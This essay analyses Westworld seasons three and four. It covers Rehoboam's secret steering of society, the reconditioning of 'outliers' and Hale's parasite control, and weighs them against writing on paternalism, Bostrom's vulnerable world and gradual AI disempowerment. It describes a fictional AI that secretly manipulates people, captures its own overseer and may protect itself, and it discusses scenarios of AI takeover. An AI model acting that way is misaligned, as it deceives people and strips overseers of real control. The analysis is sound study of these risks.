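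The rest of the evidence comes from Serac's machines. *Westworld y el canon conservador* (Barría-Rodríguez, 2021, in *Atenea*) quotes a speech by Solomon, Rehoboam's predecessor. Solomon says that the world collapsed in all its projections until Serac began removing outliers, and that crime and hunger then fell worldwide. In the season finale, Serac has Caleb ask Rehoboam what would follow from the plan Solomon gave Caleb, which is to remove Rehoboam and let people act on their own. According to Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Ending Explained*, Rehoboam predicts mass deaths over the next six to ten years, then population collapses, and the end of humanity within 50 to 125 years.

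That forecast starts from a world already rioting over Dolores's leak, so it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had built Rehoboam. Bernard also casts doubt on the second step when he says Serac and his brother were "just stalling" a disaster that was always going to happen. If he is right, steering only delays the disaster, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime.

The third step has the least support. Serac can threaten to devalue Brazil's currency to make its president comply. With that much power over governments, he could first try to make them give up their nuclear weapons. He also can't know how help would have changed Caleb's life because, as CBR notes, the system devotes no resources to improving it.

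### What happens to outliers

Liam Dempsey Sr., who financed Rehoboam, learns how outliers are treated when he visits a laboratory and sees hundreds of people in cells, including Serac's brother Jean Mi. According to Westworld Wiki, Serac tells Dempsey he can help them by changing their DNA and personalities. Caleb's treatment combines drugs, augmented-reality goggles and constant retelling of his war story, and he leaves with false memories.

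The Ringer (2020) puts the success rate for changing patients at 10%. Staff freeze the thousands of patients they can't change until somebody works out how to correct them. The Daily Dot reports that the records usually list these patients as dead or missing. Serac has recorded a message to welcome Jean Mi back once his flaws are gone.

Solomon sees another advantage in removing outliers: they leave no children. Caleb is one of the few successes and lives in freedom, but his file, as CBR quotes it, reads "Marriage Not Recommended, Children Not Allowed." He is therefore banned from having children, at least on paper, though the series doesn't explain how the system would enforce this.

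Serac's system then uses reconditioned outliers to round up the others. Caleb and his army friend Francis receive their targets through Rico, the crime app, while drugs make them believe they are still soldiers hunting insurgents. One target is Whitman, the head of the company that makes the drugs, whom Rehoboam has classed as an outlier for asking too many questions. TV Obsessive reports that Whitman warns Caleb that Rico will offer Francis a large sum to kill him. When the offer arrives, Francis draws his gun, but Caleb shoots first. Caleb later remembers Francis as a casualty of war.

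Barría-Rodríguez writes that Rehoboam contains outliers rather than eliminating them. That fits the frozen patients but not the order to kill Caleb. TV Obsessive concludes that the system had outliers killed if they were still at large.

It is also unclear what makes someone an outlier. Doux Reviews (2020) finds only a vague suggestion of mental illness or destructive tendencies. Barría-Rodríguez's list includes murderers, extremists, addicts, people with schizophrenia, the poor, and people who ask those in power too many questions. Some of these people may be dangerous to others, but Whitman is a threat mainly because he could expose Serac's secret.

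The A.V. Club's *Secrets are revealed in an unrevealing way on Westworld* remarks that, to Serac, people are just another version of hosts. His centres do resemble Delos's workshops, since they alter the memories of those who go back to work and keep those who can't in cold storage.

### Paternalism or sacrifice

Barría-Rodríguez calls Serac's outlook radically paternalist because Serac assumes that humans can't manage their own affairs. This is a fair description of his attitude to humanity as a whole, but it fits his treatment of particular people much less well.

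In *Paternalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will promote that person's good.

Keeping Caleb out of office work meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Nobody thinks a desk job would be bad for him. The system withholds it because it predicts a better return from investing in someone else. Even if paternalism is sometimes right, that doesn't justify sacrificing Caleb's career for other people's benefit.

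A real paternalist, whether soft or hard, would have responded to the suicide forecast differently, by sending someone to talk to Caleb. Soft paternalists would interfere only to find out whether a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. In John Stuart Mill's example, they may stop a man from walking onto a damaged bridge until they are sure he knows about the damage. Hard paternalists may stop him even if he knows. Dworkin suggests that people who know they can become depressed would all agree at least to short-term intervention against suicide, to check for depression and try to cure it.

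Reconditioning comes closer to Dworkin's definition of paternalism. Serac tells Dempsey that he is helping the patients, and the message to Jean Mi suggests that he means it. This would be strong paternalism, which overrides a person's goals as well as their choice of means. But Serac also wants to remove a threat, and Dworkin's third condition requires that he act only because he believes it is good for the patient. Dworkin himself asks whether "only" makes this condition too strict.

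Serac might argue that he is restraining a few people to protect everyone. His justification would then be preventing harm to others, rather than paternalism. A government that bans the manufacture of cigarettes also restrains some people to protect others, but the ban is paternalistic because informed smokers accept the risk. Outliers, as Serac sees them, are more like a factory that pollutes the air, because the people they harm have not accepted the risk.

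Dworkin's earlier essay, also called *Paternalism*, starts from Mill's principle that society may interfere with an adult's liberty only to protect itself or other people. The principle could permit the police to stop a bomber, but it doesn't justify denying Caleb a career because of a forecast that he will kill himself. Dworkin disagrees with Mill and defends some interference for a person's own good. That doesn't help Serac much either, because Caleb wasn't denied a career for his own good.

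Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models similarly distinguishes risks to oneself from risks to others. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only them, the model should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. That person can also ignore the model's advice or ask someone else, but Caleb can't do either with Rehoboam.

### Hobbes, Burke and de Maistre

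Barría-Rodríguez analyses all eight episodes of season three and concludes that Rehoboam is the ultimate machine of counter-revolution. He compares it with the absolute state of Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who argued that people who each follow their own judgment end up at war, and that they escape by obeying a power that protects them. He also draws on Edmund Burke, the British critic of the French Revolution, for the idea that people who can't restrain their own appetites need restraint from outside. He takes the hope that a counter-revolution can restore lasting calm from Joseph de Maistre, a Savoyard royalist.

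Serac's fear of disorder is closest to Hobbes's, but Hobbes's subjects know whom they are obeying and why. Rehoboam's subjects can't exchange obedience for protection because they don't know that anyone has made the offer. Burke is a less natural precursor to Serac, because a machine that plans every career is close to what conservatives since Burke have feared. As Barría-Rodríguez acknowledges, they have rejected the idea that reason can design a society from above, partly because knowledge is scattered among many people.

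The study also compares the use of outliers against outliers to James Madison's design for the American government, in which rival interests check one another. But Madison wanted to check people in power, whereas Caleb and Francis check each other and have no way to check Serac.

By Barría-Rodríguez's count, half of humanity received no bad news when Dolores released the files. He asks whether the people Rehoboam had failed were entitled to destroy a system that worked for the rest. The question is hard only if the comfortable half needed Caleb to keep working in construction, which is the third step of Serac's argument.

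### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most developed academic argument of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, and sooner or later some people would use it.

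His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts, even ones that over 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race.
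- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

He uses "devastation" to mean an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

Serac tries to change all three features, using surveillance and armed teams for the first, threats to presidents for the second, and reconditioning for the third. Bostrom expects little from changing people's motives. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from them by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to do so.

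An example shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 such people, and the number needed for a catastrophe is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. If Serac catches half of them, the chance that the remaining 500 are enough is

log 500 ÷ log 1,000 ≈ 0.90,

so the risk falls by a tenth. If he catches 900, the chance is still log 100 ÷ log 1,000, or about 67%. This explains why Serac feels that he must find every last outlier. It also means that a programme which misses one in ten could leave most of the danger in place.

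Bostrom puts more weight on policing and global governance. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and an officer can ask the wearer to explain. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He also argues that such a system might take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery could leave only days to respond. This supports Serac's decision not to wait for another disaster like the destruction of Paris.

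But Bostrom's argument supports a much narrower power than Rehoboam's. It supports being able to stop acts that almost everyone condemns, but gives no reason to choose people's jobs or partners. The kind of power needed also depends on who destroyed Paris. If one state attacked another, watching private citizens would do little to prevent a repeat, and governments would need a way to restrain each other. The series' records call the event only a "Thermonuclear Incident", which doesn't identify who was responsible.

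Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers no overall verdict on surveillance or world government, but warns that they could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and create a single point of failure for the whole world. As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system can operate. He also concedes, in a passage Serac could quote in his own defence, that as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, a dominant superpower could impose the solution in an emergency.

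### Checking a forecast of extinction

Rehoboam itself produced the prediction that humanity can't survive without it. Inverse objects that Serac's pursuit of outliers corrupts the data by creating people who know about the system. Rehoboam also has to predict how people would live without its steering, but all its recent data come from a world it steers.

Serac can fairly answer that nobody can test a forecast of extinction by waiting to see, and that Solomon produced the same forecast. But he and his brother built both machines, so the machines may share a mistake. He could have recorded Rehoboam's predictions for one city, loosened control there for a few years, and compared the predictions with what happened. A mismatch would be a reason to doubt the extinction forecast, although a match wouldn't prove it for the whole world.

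Serac's better answer is that he doesn't need certainty. If eight billion people are alive and the forecast has only a 10% chance of being right, ignoring it means an expected loss of 800 million lives, before counting anyone born later. But this argument works only if steering carries no similar risk. If controlling people in secret has a 10% chance of causing an equally deadly collapse, the risks are equal and the calculation gives no reason to steer. The stakes are a reason to investigate both risks, but Serac investigates only the risk of not steering.

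### Secrecy and consent

When Dempsey threatens to tell the public about the experiments, Serac says that every projection in which their work becomes known ends in extinction, and then kills him. Because the system is secret, nobody can agree to it and nobody outside it can point out its mistakes. People who come close to doing so, like Whitman, become outliers.

A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any, for example by placing healthy food at eye level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of nudging agree that governments should avoid methods that are not transparent and would defeat themselves if publicly advocated. By Serac's own forecast, his steering is not transparent and would defeat itself if he advocated it publicly.

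Serac can reply that forecasts of crowds may work only while the crowd doesn't know about them, and the riots after the leak seem to prove him right. But a sudden worldwide leak is the most disruptive way to reveal a secret. TV Obsessive points out that Dolores, too, gives people no choice about whether to see their files. Serac could have told a few independent scientists or a court. He might even have won public support. Bostrom expects people to accept drastic measures after a few great cities are destroyed, and Serac's generation had seen Paris destroyed.

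### People who cannot appeal

Every justice system punishes some innocent people, and Serac could argue that this is acceptable if one culprit can destroy a city. Bostrom thinks that if nuclear bombs were easy to make, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

Even that ratio is hard to achieve. If one person in a million is a plotter, a population of eight billion contains 8,000 of them. A test that catches 99% of plotters would find 7,920. If it also wrongly flags one harmless person in 1,000, it would catch about eight million innocent people, or roughly 1,010 for every plotter caught. To reach Bostrom's ratio, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless person in 10,000. Nothing in the series suggests that Serac has measured Rehoboam's error rate.

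Appeals would free some of the innocent, and allowing them needn't be dangerous, because prisoners could stay in custody until their hearings were over. Serac's defence is that freezing, unlike execution, is reversible. But nobody can ask for a prisoner's release without knowing he is alive, and the records may list him as dead.

### Losing the ability to steer

If Rehoboam settles disputes and assigns careers for long enough, people may forget how to do these things themselves. The danger grows with time because the system is unlikely to last forever. If it has a 2% chance of failing in any year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. After a failure, people with little practice in governing themselves would have to start at once, without the questioners Serac had removed.

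Serac would say that humanity had thousands of years of practice and still destroyed Paris. He could add that people can relearn lost skills only if they survive. That is his strongest point, but it assumes that somebody will eventually let them try. Bostrom warns that a world government controlled by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Serac has no plan to hand back control, and by the finale he depends on Rehoboam even for what to say.

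## Who was in charge of Rehoboam, and what happened when it was switched off

Officially, Rehoboam belongs to Incite, and Liam Dempsey Jr. runs the company because his father founded it, but he has almost no power over the machine. Bustle's *Dolores' Boyfriend Liam On 'Westworld' Is Actually Pretty Useless* reports that in the first episode of season three, he tells Dolores he has "read access to the outer layers but nothing deeper". He calls himself a figurehead who goes to the office and spends the money. He wants to shut the system down but can't, and he is afraid even to say who built it, because Rehoboam would report him.

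The same episode briefly shows how much people rely on the system. At a party, according to Refinery29, one of Liam's friends credits Incite with saving the world "through algorithm", and Dolores confirms that the company runs life in Los Angeles down to the traffic.

Governments are in a similar position to Liam. Presidents keep their offices, but Serac uses information from Rehoboam to bully them, as Jaworski puts it. So until the finale, he alone seems to control the machine.

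### The voice in Serac's ear

In the finale, Maeve overhears Rehoboam talking to Serac. According to Westworld Wiki's *Crisis Theory*, she begins to anticipate what he will say next, then confronts him. He has an implanted earpiece and repeats what the machine says through it. In Heavy's live recap, Rehoboam tells Maeve, "I guide them all", and Serac says, "Now I choose to listen. To obey."

Vincent Cassel, who plays Serac, says in Gizmodo's *Westworld’s Vincent Cassel on That Final Serac Twist and What’s Next* that Serac "doesn't control the machine, the machine controls him." That fits the finale, but it's harder to tell how long Rehoboam has been controlling him. When Serac threatens the president of Brazil earlier in the season, the words could be Rehoboam's or his own.

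Doux Reviews suspects that Rehoboam cares more about removing threats to itself than about helping humanity. Its efforts to remove those threats can't settle this, because it forecasts that humanity will die out without it, so a machine trying to save humanity would protect itself too. The ending is some evidence against the suspicion, because Rehoboam obeys Caleb's order to erase itself once he has command.

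Serac could presumably have given the same order on any earlier day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end civilisation or human influence over it, warns that people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence. Serac is an extreme example, because he still has the right to overrule Rehoboam but no longer forms the opinions he would need to do so.

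*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, argues that deferring to AI becomes disempowering when it distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to judgments or actions that aren't authentically theirs. Serac wanted order long before he obeyed Rehoboam, so that value is probably his own. But his picture of the world may be distorted, because nearly everything he knows about it comes from Rehoboam, whose orders he follows.

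### From the files to the shutdown

Rehoboam's end begins in the fifth episode, when Dolores decides to send everyone in the world their file. Liam, by then her captive, warns that this could cause many suicides and murders. Caleb answers that he would rather live with chaos. Dolores's copy of Martin Connells sends the files from inside Incite, and passengers on a subway train start reading how and when they will probably die. Ash, one of Caleb's partners in crime, soon shoots and kills Liam in anger at what Incite has done with people's data.

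By the finale, cars are burning in Los Angeles and riot police have surrounded Incite's building. Doux Reviews points out that Dolores is paying for the protests, partly to keep Serac's guards busy, so the size of the crowds is a poor measure of public anger.

Caleb gets through the crowds with a drive that holds Solomon's plan. Maeve, who is still working for Serac, stops him at the control panel, and Serac crushes the drive. Serac has also connected Dolores to Rehoboam. His technicians are searching her memories for the key to Delos's guest data and deleting each memory after reading it.

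According to The Daily Dot, this search of Dolores's mind gives Caleb control of Rehoboam. Maeve changes sides, kills the guards and wounds Serac. He tells Rehoboam to call the police, but it does not comply.

Although Caleb has heard Rehoboam's forecast of extinction, he tells it to erase itself. According to Heavy, he says that Dolores gave him a choice and "I believe the rest of the world deserves one too". He makes this decision without consulting the rest of the world, which would have been impractical during the riots. Serac begs the machine to answer him, which Doux Reviews interprets as a plea to his dead or missing brother. Caleb and Maeve walk outside and watch the city burn.

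### The wars that followed

Season four opens seven years after the shutdown, so viewers never see how people found work or kept the hospitals running in the first weeks without Rehoboam. Meinecke (2023) observes in *Review of Westworld, season 4* that this gap lets the series begin from "an almost blank slate".

Winter Is Coming's *Westworld season 4 finale is a bleak reset for the series* (2022) mentions a "war to free humanity from Rehoboam", after which Maeve sat by Caleb's hospital bed for weeks. Looper's *The Ending Of Westworld Season 4 Episode 4 Explained* says he was hurt in his and Maeve's attack on Rehoboam. Caleb walks out of Incite at the end of season three, so this was probably a later battle, and deleting Rehoboam may not have destroyed everything connected to it.

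Humans then lost a different war to the host with Charlotte Hale's face. She won by infecting children with her parasite, according to TV Insider's *‘Westworld’ Kind of, Sort of Kills Off a Major Character*.

The slaughter at the end of season four is weak evidence that Rehoboam was right. Looper's recap of the finale says the machine predicted a population collapse in 23 years and calls the slaughter perfectly timed. But season four's 23-year jump begins seven years after the shutdown, so the slaughter comes about thirty years after it. Recaps also give different dates for the forecast, which makes it likely that one will come close. Doux Reviews has a series of disasters within 25 to 70 years, while Gizmodo has possible extinction within 250.

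The cause of the collapse matters more than its date, because Rehoboam was forecasting what people would do without its guidance, not an invasion by hosts. In a scene after the credits of season three, Hale already has hundreds of machines printing hosts. Rehoboam might have detected her in time, as it detected Dolores, or it might have mistaken her for the human Hale it had on file. We therefore can't tell from season four whether Caleb was wrong to switch Rehoboam off.

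### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose influence over its own civilisation without a coup or any AI that seeks power. Kulveit et al. also presented the argument as a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

They begin by asking why institutions serve people. One reason is that people force them to, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things. The other is that institutions depend on people's work and judgment. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society whose institutions could do without people.

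About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies produce coffee because people want it and earn the money to buy it. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, that money stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. A company that keeps humans in charge out of principle may lose to one that doesn't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines more necessary.

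Good wages wouldn't be a reliable sign of safety. In one simplified scenario in the paper, automation raises wages at first, but they collapse before machines have taken over every task.

States also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil money, which political scientists call rentier states, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect as oil money, and automated police and weapons would replace the people who might refuse an order.

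An idea that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them, which protects people from harmful culture. But an idea that AI systems can create and pass on to each other no longer needs healthy human believers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, calls this a great point, noting that until now culture has had to keep people productive, and therefore alive.

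People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income and workers receive 60. AI then raises the total to 1,000, of which workers receive 100. Their income has risen by two-thirds, but their share has fallen from 60% to 10%. If the government taxes all income at the same rate, only a tenth of its revenue now comes from workers, so it has less to lose by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

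Losses in one area also speed up losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which helps them replace more. Even a sensible remedy can make things worse elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits to support everyone who has lost a job, people become dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first in this spiral because culture is where people form the values they bring to politics and economics. It says the process has already begun, with recommendation algorithms shifting elections and eroding trust in institutions, but it cites only a 2014 work for this. The wider argument holds even if culture doesn't come first, since the trouble could start in any of the three areas.

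### Objections to the argument

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios let technology drive events while people hardly resist. He says they count only the feedback that makes matters worse. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, fought over them and changed their course. He expects conflict over AI to begin before the most advanced systems arrive, because people see them coming, and calls this break a "social singularity".

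Resistance matters because it can reduce how much a loss of influence in one area spreads to others. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and every point lost in one area leads to a loss of half a point in the next. The total loss is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... = 20 points. If protests and new laws reduce the knock-on loss to a fifth of a point, the total is only 12.5. But if each lost point leads to the loss of a full point or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to look for early signs of such feedback loops, but they don't estimate how strong the loops are.

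Jedlička is a little unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which does consider resistance and explains how it could fail. For example, a government that regulates culture to protect people gains power over what they think. This shows that a remedy can backfire, but not that it usually will. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter on the paper similarly asks for more concrete scenarios and more evidence like that it offers on rentier states.

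*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes that governments tax the use of AI before they lose their reason to look after citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many Saudis and Omanis live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed, so these countries are better examples of relative disempowerment than of poverty.

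Researchers also disagree about whether well-behaved AI would solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would not, because every system could do what its owner asked while society drifted away from what people want. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* disagrees, pointing to corrigible AI, which lets people correct it. If everyone had an honest AI adviser, they could ask it where a policy was leading and oppose the policy in time. This would help voters a good deal, but it would help a company less if the honest advice was to replace its staff or go bankrupt.

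### What being in control means

Much of the debate about losing control lacks a definition of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. A person who wants the sun to rise tomorrow doesn't control the sun, because it will rise anyway.

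They set four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and change them later.
- They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and acting.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety.
- The goals of the different parts of a system must fit together well enough.

Control also depends on whose goals are in question and at what level. Caleb controls which crimes he accepts from the Rico app but not whether he can have a career.

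Serac fails the first two requirements because Rehoboam does most of the sensing and deciding for him, and he no longer changes its goals. Liam doesn't meet even the first, because he can't see what the machine is doing or act on it.

Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For a time after the shutdown, neither humans nor Rehoboam may control very much. Caleb's order lets people choose their own goals again, but it also removes the system through which they got jobs and moved around the city. A man who decides to become a teacher still needs a working school to hire him.

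### Season three compared with the theory

The plot resembles gradual disempowerment in how people live under Rehoboam, but not in how they came to live that way.

| | Season three | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Rehoboam allocates jobs and runs the traffic | Companies and states can't compete without AI |
| Opacity | Incite has lost track of the machine's strategies | Laws and markets become too complex for people to follow |
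| Figureheads | Liam heads Incite; Serac repeats the machine's words | Politicians approve what AI recommends |
| Comfort | Many people do well and don't object | People may get richer as their influence shrinks |
| Systems | One | Many, often in competition |
| Designer | Serac and his brother | None needed |
| Plan | Secret | None needed; people follow their own incentives |
| Shutdown | One order from Caleb | Nobody can give such an order |

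The figureheads match less closely than the table suggests. Serac threatens presidents, so they know they have lost power and who took it. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), elections continue and representatives approve what algorithms recommend. Nobody silences the opposition, but people can't follow the algorithms' reasoning well enough to argue with it, and a president may never realise what has happened.

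The economy in season three also differs from one under gradual disempowerment. People have lost the freedom to choose their work, but Rehoboam's world still needs human workers, which is why the system assigns Caleb to a building site. If all the workers like Caleb stopped work on the same day, Serac would have to negotiate with them. Under gradual disempowerment, people lose that bargaining power because machines can do their jobs.

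The riots are closer to Jedlička's view. The people on the subway accept the system until they read what it has decided about them, and then many of them turn on it. But they can read this only because Dolores steals the secret and sends it to everyone at once. Without a secret plan, there would be no file to leak, and people would have to work out from many small changes that they were losing influence.

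### Switching off a system that people depend on

People can depend on a machine and still control it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people delegate decisions all the time while keeping ways to change the rules. By its definition, disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Rehoboam's off switch is such a means, but each job that people hand over to the machine makes switching it off more harmful, and a responsible person might never dare to do so if it would also stop food deliveries.

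*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how integrating AI deeply into society can create weakness across the whole system. In an invented example, a city has 20 essential services that rely on Rehoboam, and each has a 95% chance of coping on the first day after a shutdown. If the services are independent, the chance that all 20 cope is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If practice raises each service's chance to 99.5%, the combined chance rises to about 90%.

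Services depend on each other, so a hospital that could manage without Rehoboam may still fail if the power company can't. This is a good reason to withdraw a system from one service at a time, while the other services can help and the system can take over again if something goes wrong.

Caleb could have started by ordering Rehoboam to stop steering people but keep the traffic moving. Employers would no longer have received its forecasts, and Serac's centres would have stopped reconditioning people. Engineers could then have listed every service that relied on the machine and found people to run each one. They could have handed one district over to those people first, watched it for a few months, and moved on to the next when it worked. Before deleting anything, someone should have copied the records of Serac's frozen prisoners, since official files list many of them as dead.

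A withdrawal like this would have needed supervisors the public trusted. They would have had to check for themselves whether the district still had working hospitals and enough food, rather than rely on Rehoboam's reports.

Caleb had good reasons to shut Rehoboam down at once. Rioters were outside the building, Serac was still alive, and Dolores had just shown that someone could seize command of the machine through a connection its owner thought was safe. If Hale had taken it next, she would have had a file on almost every human being. A staged withdrawal keeps a dangerous machine running for months, so it is safer only if someone can guard the machine during that time, and Caleb had few people besides Maeve to do that.

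He also didn't cause all the disruption. The files had already set off riots around the world, and after reading them few people would have trusted Rehoboam to keep running anything. The best time for a staged withdrawal was years earlier, when Serac still had command and the streets were quiet, but by his own account he had chosen to obey Rehoboam.

Withdrawing from many competing systems would be harder still. A company that gives up AI while its competitors keep it may lose its customers, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least power. They suggest measuring how much of the economy AI controls, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the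 harder people will try to get around it. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, though they believe intervention is still possible.

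## Season four: hosts put human beings on loops

Rehoboam steered people mostly by closing off jobs and partners, so Caleb could still decide how to spend his evenings. In season four, people lose that freedom too, because the host with Charlotte Hale's face and a copy of Dolores's mind controls their movements with a parasite and a sound.

### The flies, the tower and Christina

Hale begins in a new Delos park modelled on the 1920s. In a laboratory underneath, flies infect human captives with the parasite, and a transmitter plays tones that make the captives act against their will, even kill themselves. Guests then catch the parasite and take it home. Lisa Joy, in an interview quoted by GamesRadar+, called the park "the ultimate place to start a plague from" because its visitors come from all over the world.

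Hale's plan takes a generation to work. In Westworld Wiki's *Generation Loss*, an account of the fourth episode, she explains that adults always resisted the parasite somewhat because their brains had become too rigid. In children, it grew along with the brain. By the time those children are adults, she controls the world, 23 years after the original Caleb died in the park and about thirty years after he deleted Rehoboam.

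A huge white tower stands in New York harbour in place of the Statue of Liberty. When it chimes, everyone in the street freezes until it chimes again, then carries on as if nothing had happened. Hosts visit the city much as guests once visited Westworld. Hale has pedestrians pair up and dance, and TVLine describes a pianist who plays song after song for her, leaving bits of his fingers on the keys.

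Most of the time, people follow storylines. Christina writes them at a company called Olympiad Entertainment, where she thinks she is inventing minor characters for video games. A stranger called Peter keeps phoning to tell her that she is controlling his life, then jumps to his death in front of her. She later finds that one of her old stories matches what happened to him. With Teddy's encouragement, she learns that she can also change people's behaviour on the spot. In a restricted part of Olympiad's database, she discovers that the whole city is living out her stories. Christina herself is a program in a simulation, so nobody in the street can see her.

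Ordinary people notice almost nothing, and according to TV Insider's *‘Westworld’: The Host in Black Questions the Nature of His Reality (RECAP)*, only outliers and hosts can see the tower. The Independent's *Westworld season 4, episode 4 recap* guesses that Hale commands everyone else not to notice it, which would be the human version of "It doesn't look like anything to me." Christina's roommate, Maya, has nightmares in which flies attack her family, but these are poor evidence that real people have buried memories of the infection, because the finale reveals that Christina invented Maya inside the simulation.

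### Host loops and human loops

Hale copies Delos's methods closely, though she has to replace the parts that depended on the hosts' software.

| | Hosts in season one | Humans in season four |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the script | Lee Sizemore and his staff | Christina |
| What enforces it | The hosts' code and staff commands | The parasite and the tower's tones |
| What the controllers erase or hide | Memories of earlier storylines; signs of the outside world | The sight of the tower |
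| How they detect deviation | Alerts about stray hosts; interviews | Hale's system identifies outliers; drones patrol the desert |
| What happens to those who deviate | Repair, reset or cold storage | Hosts hunt and kill them |

Delos wrote loops to entertain its guests. Hale's loops entertain hosts, but according to The Independent's *Westworld season 4 episode 5 recap*, they are also meant to keep humans too busy to question their reality.

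Hale's control of humans is also cruder than Delos's control of hosts. Technicians can rebuild a host overnight, but not the pianist's fingers. A host also carries its restraints in its code, so most of the others still apply when it strays from its loop. Hale controls people from outside, through the tones, and has no second restraint for someone who stops responding to them. This may be why she has outliers killed instead of repaired.

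### Immune humans and dying hosts

Some people suddenly become immune, according to Gizmodo Australia, and Caleb was the first. In the park, Hale orders him to shoot Maeve, but he shoots the host William instead. Caleb starts to tell Hale that he could disobey because he has something she lacks, but William shoots Maeve before Caleb can finish. Over the next 23 years, Hale makes copy after copy of Caleb, trying to understand what made him resist.

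Hale turns the hunting of outliers into a game for hosts, which leads to the first failure of her regime. A host called Hope kills an outlier, screams that she has won and deserves a higher reward, and then kills herself. Hale says 38 hosts have killed themselves after contact with outliers, and she believes the outliers are infecting them. According to TV Insider, Caleb's 278th copy instead says the hosts are killing themselves to get away from her.

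Hale's figure can't show which explanation is right, because she doesn't mention how many hosts met an outlier and lived. Her 38 deaths would be nearly all the exposed hosts if 40 had met one, but fewer than 1% if 4,000 had, and she would then need to compare that rate with the rate among hosts who had never met an outlier. Even a much higher rate would fit both explanations, since a host might learn from an outlier that disobedience is possible. A better test would be to let some of the exposed hosts live wherever they liked, outside her command, and see whether fewer of them died, as they should if Caleb is right.

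Hale does nearly the opposite. According to *Metanoia*, Westworld Wiki's account of the seventh episode, she decides to close the cities, put humanity into storage and force the surviving hosts to "transcend", which means giving up their human-looking bodies for machine ones. This is another order for the hosts to follow, although escaping her orders may be why they were dying.

Hale's enforcer, the host William, has already begun to waver. She sends him to kill an outlier who resembles the human William's late wife, but he can't do it. He takes his doubts to the human William, whom Hale keeps frozen, and asks what he himself is. When Hale announces that the cities will close, the human William tells his copy, "We're not here to transcend, we're here to destroy," as quoted in SlashFilm's *In Westworld Season 4, Episode 7, It All Comes Down To This*.

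### The order to fight

Christina and William attack the system on the same day without knowing about each other. She has Olympiad's writers smash their consoles and burn their papers, sends the guards home and unlocks Caleb's cell. He kills the human he was copied from, shoots Maeve, Hale and Bernard, and uses the tower to start a fight to the death. The Independent's *Westworld season 4, episode 7 recap* quotes his wish for everyone to fight "'til no-one remains but the cockroaches." Christina tells the people around her to stop, but the tones override her commands.

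She has destroyed the scripts, but people still have the parasite and the tower still works, so they will obey whoever reaches the controls next. The killing continues after the tower is blown up, and its destruction makes things worse because nobody can use it to send an order to stop.

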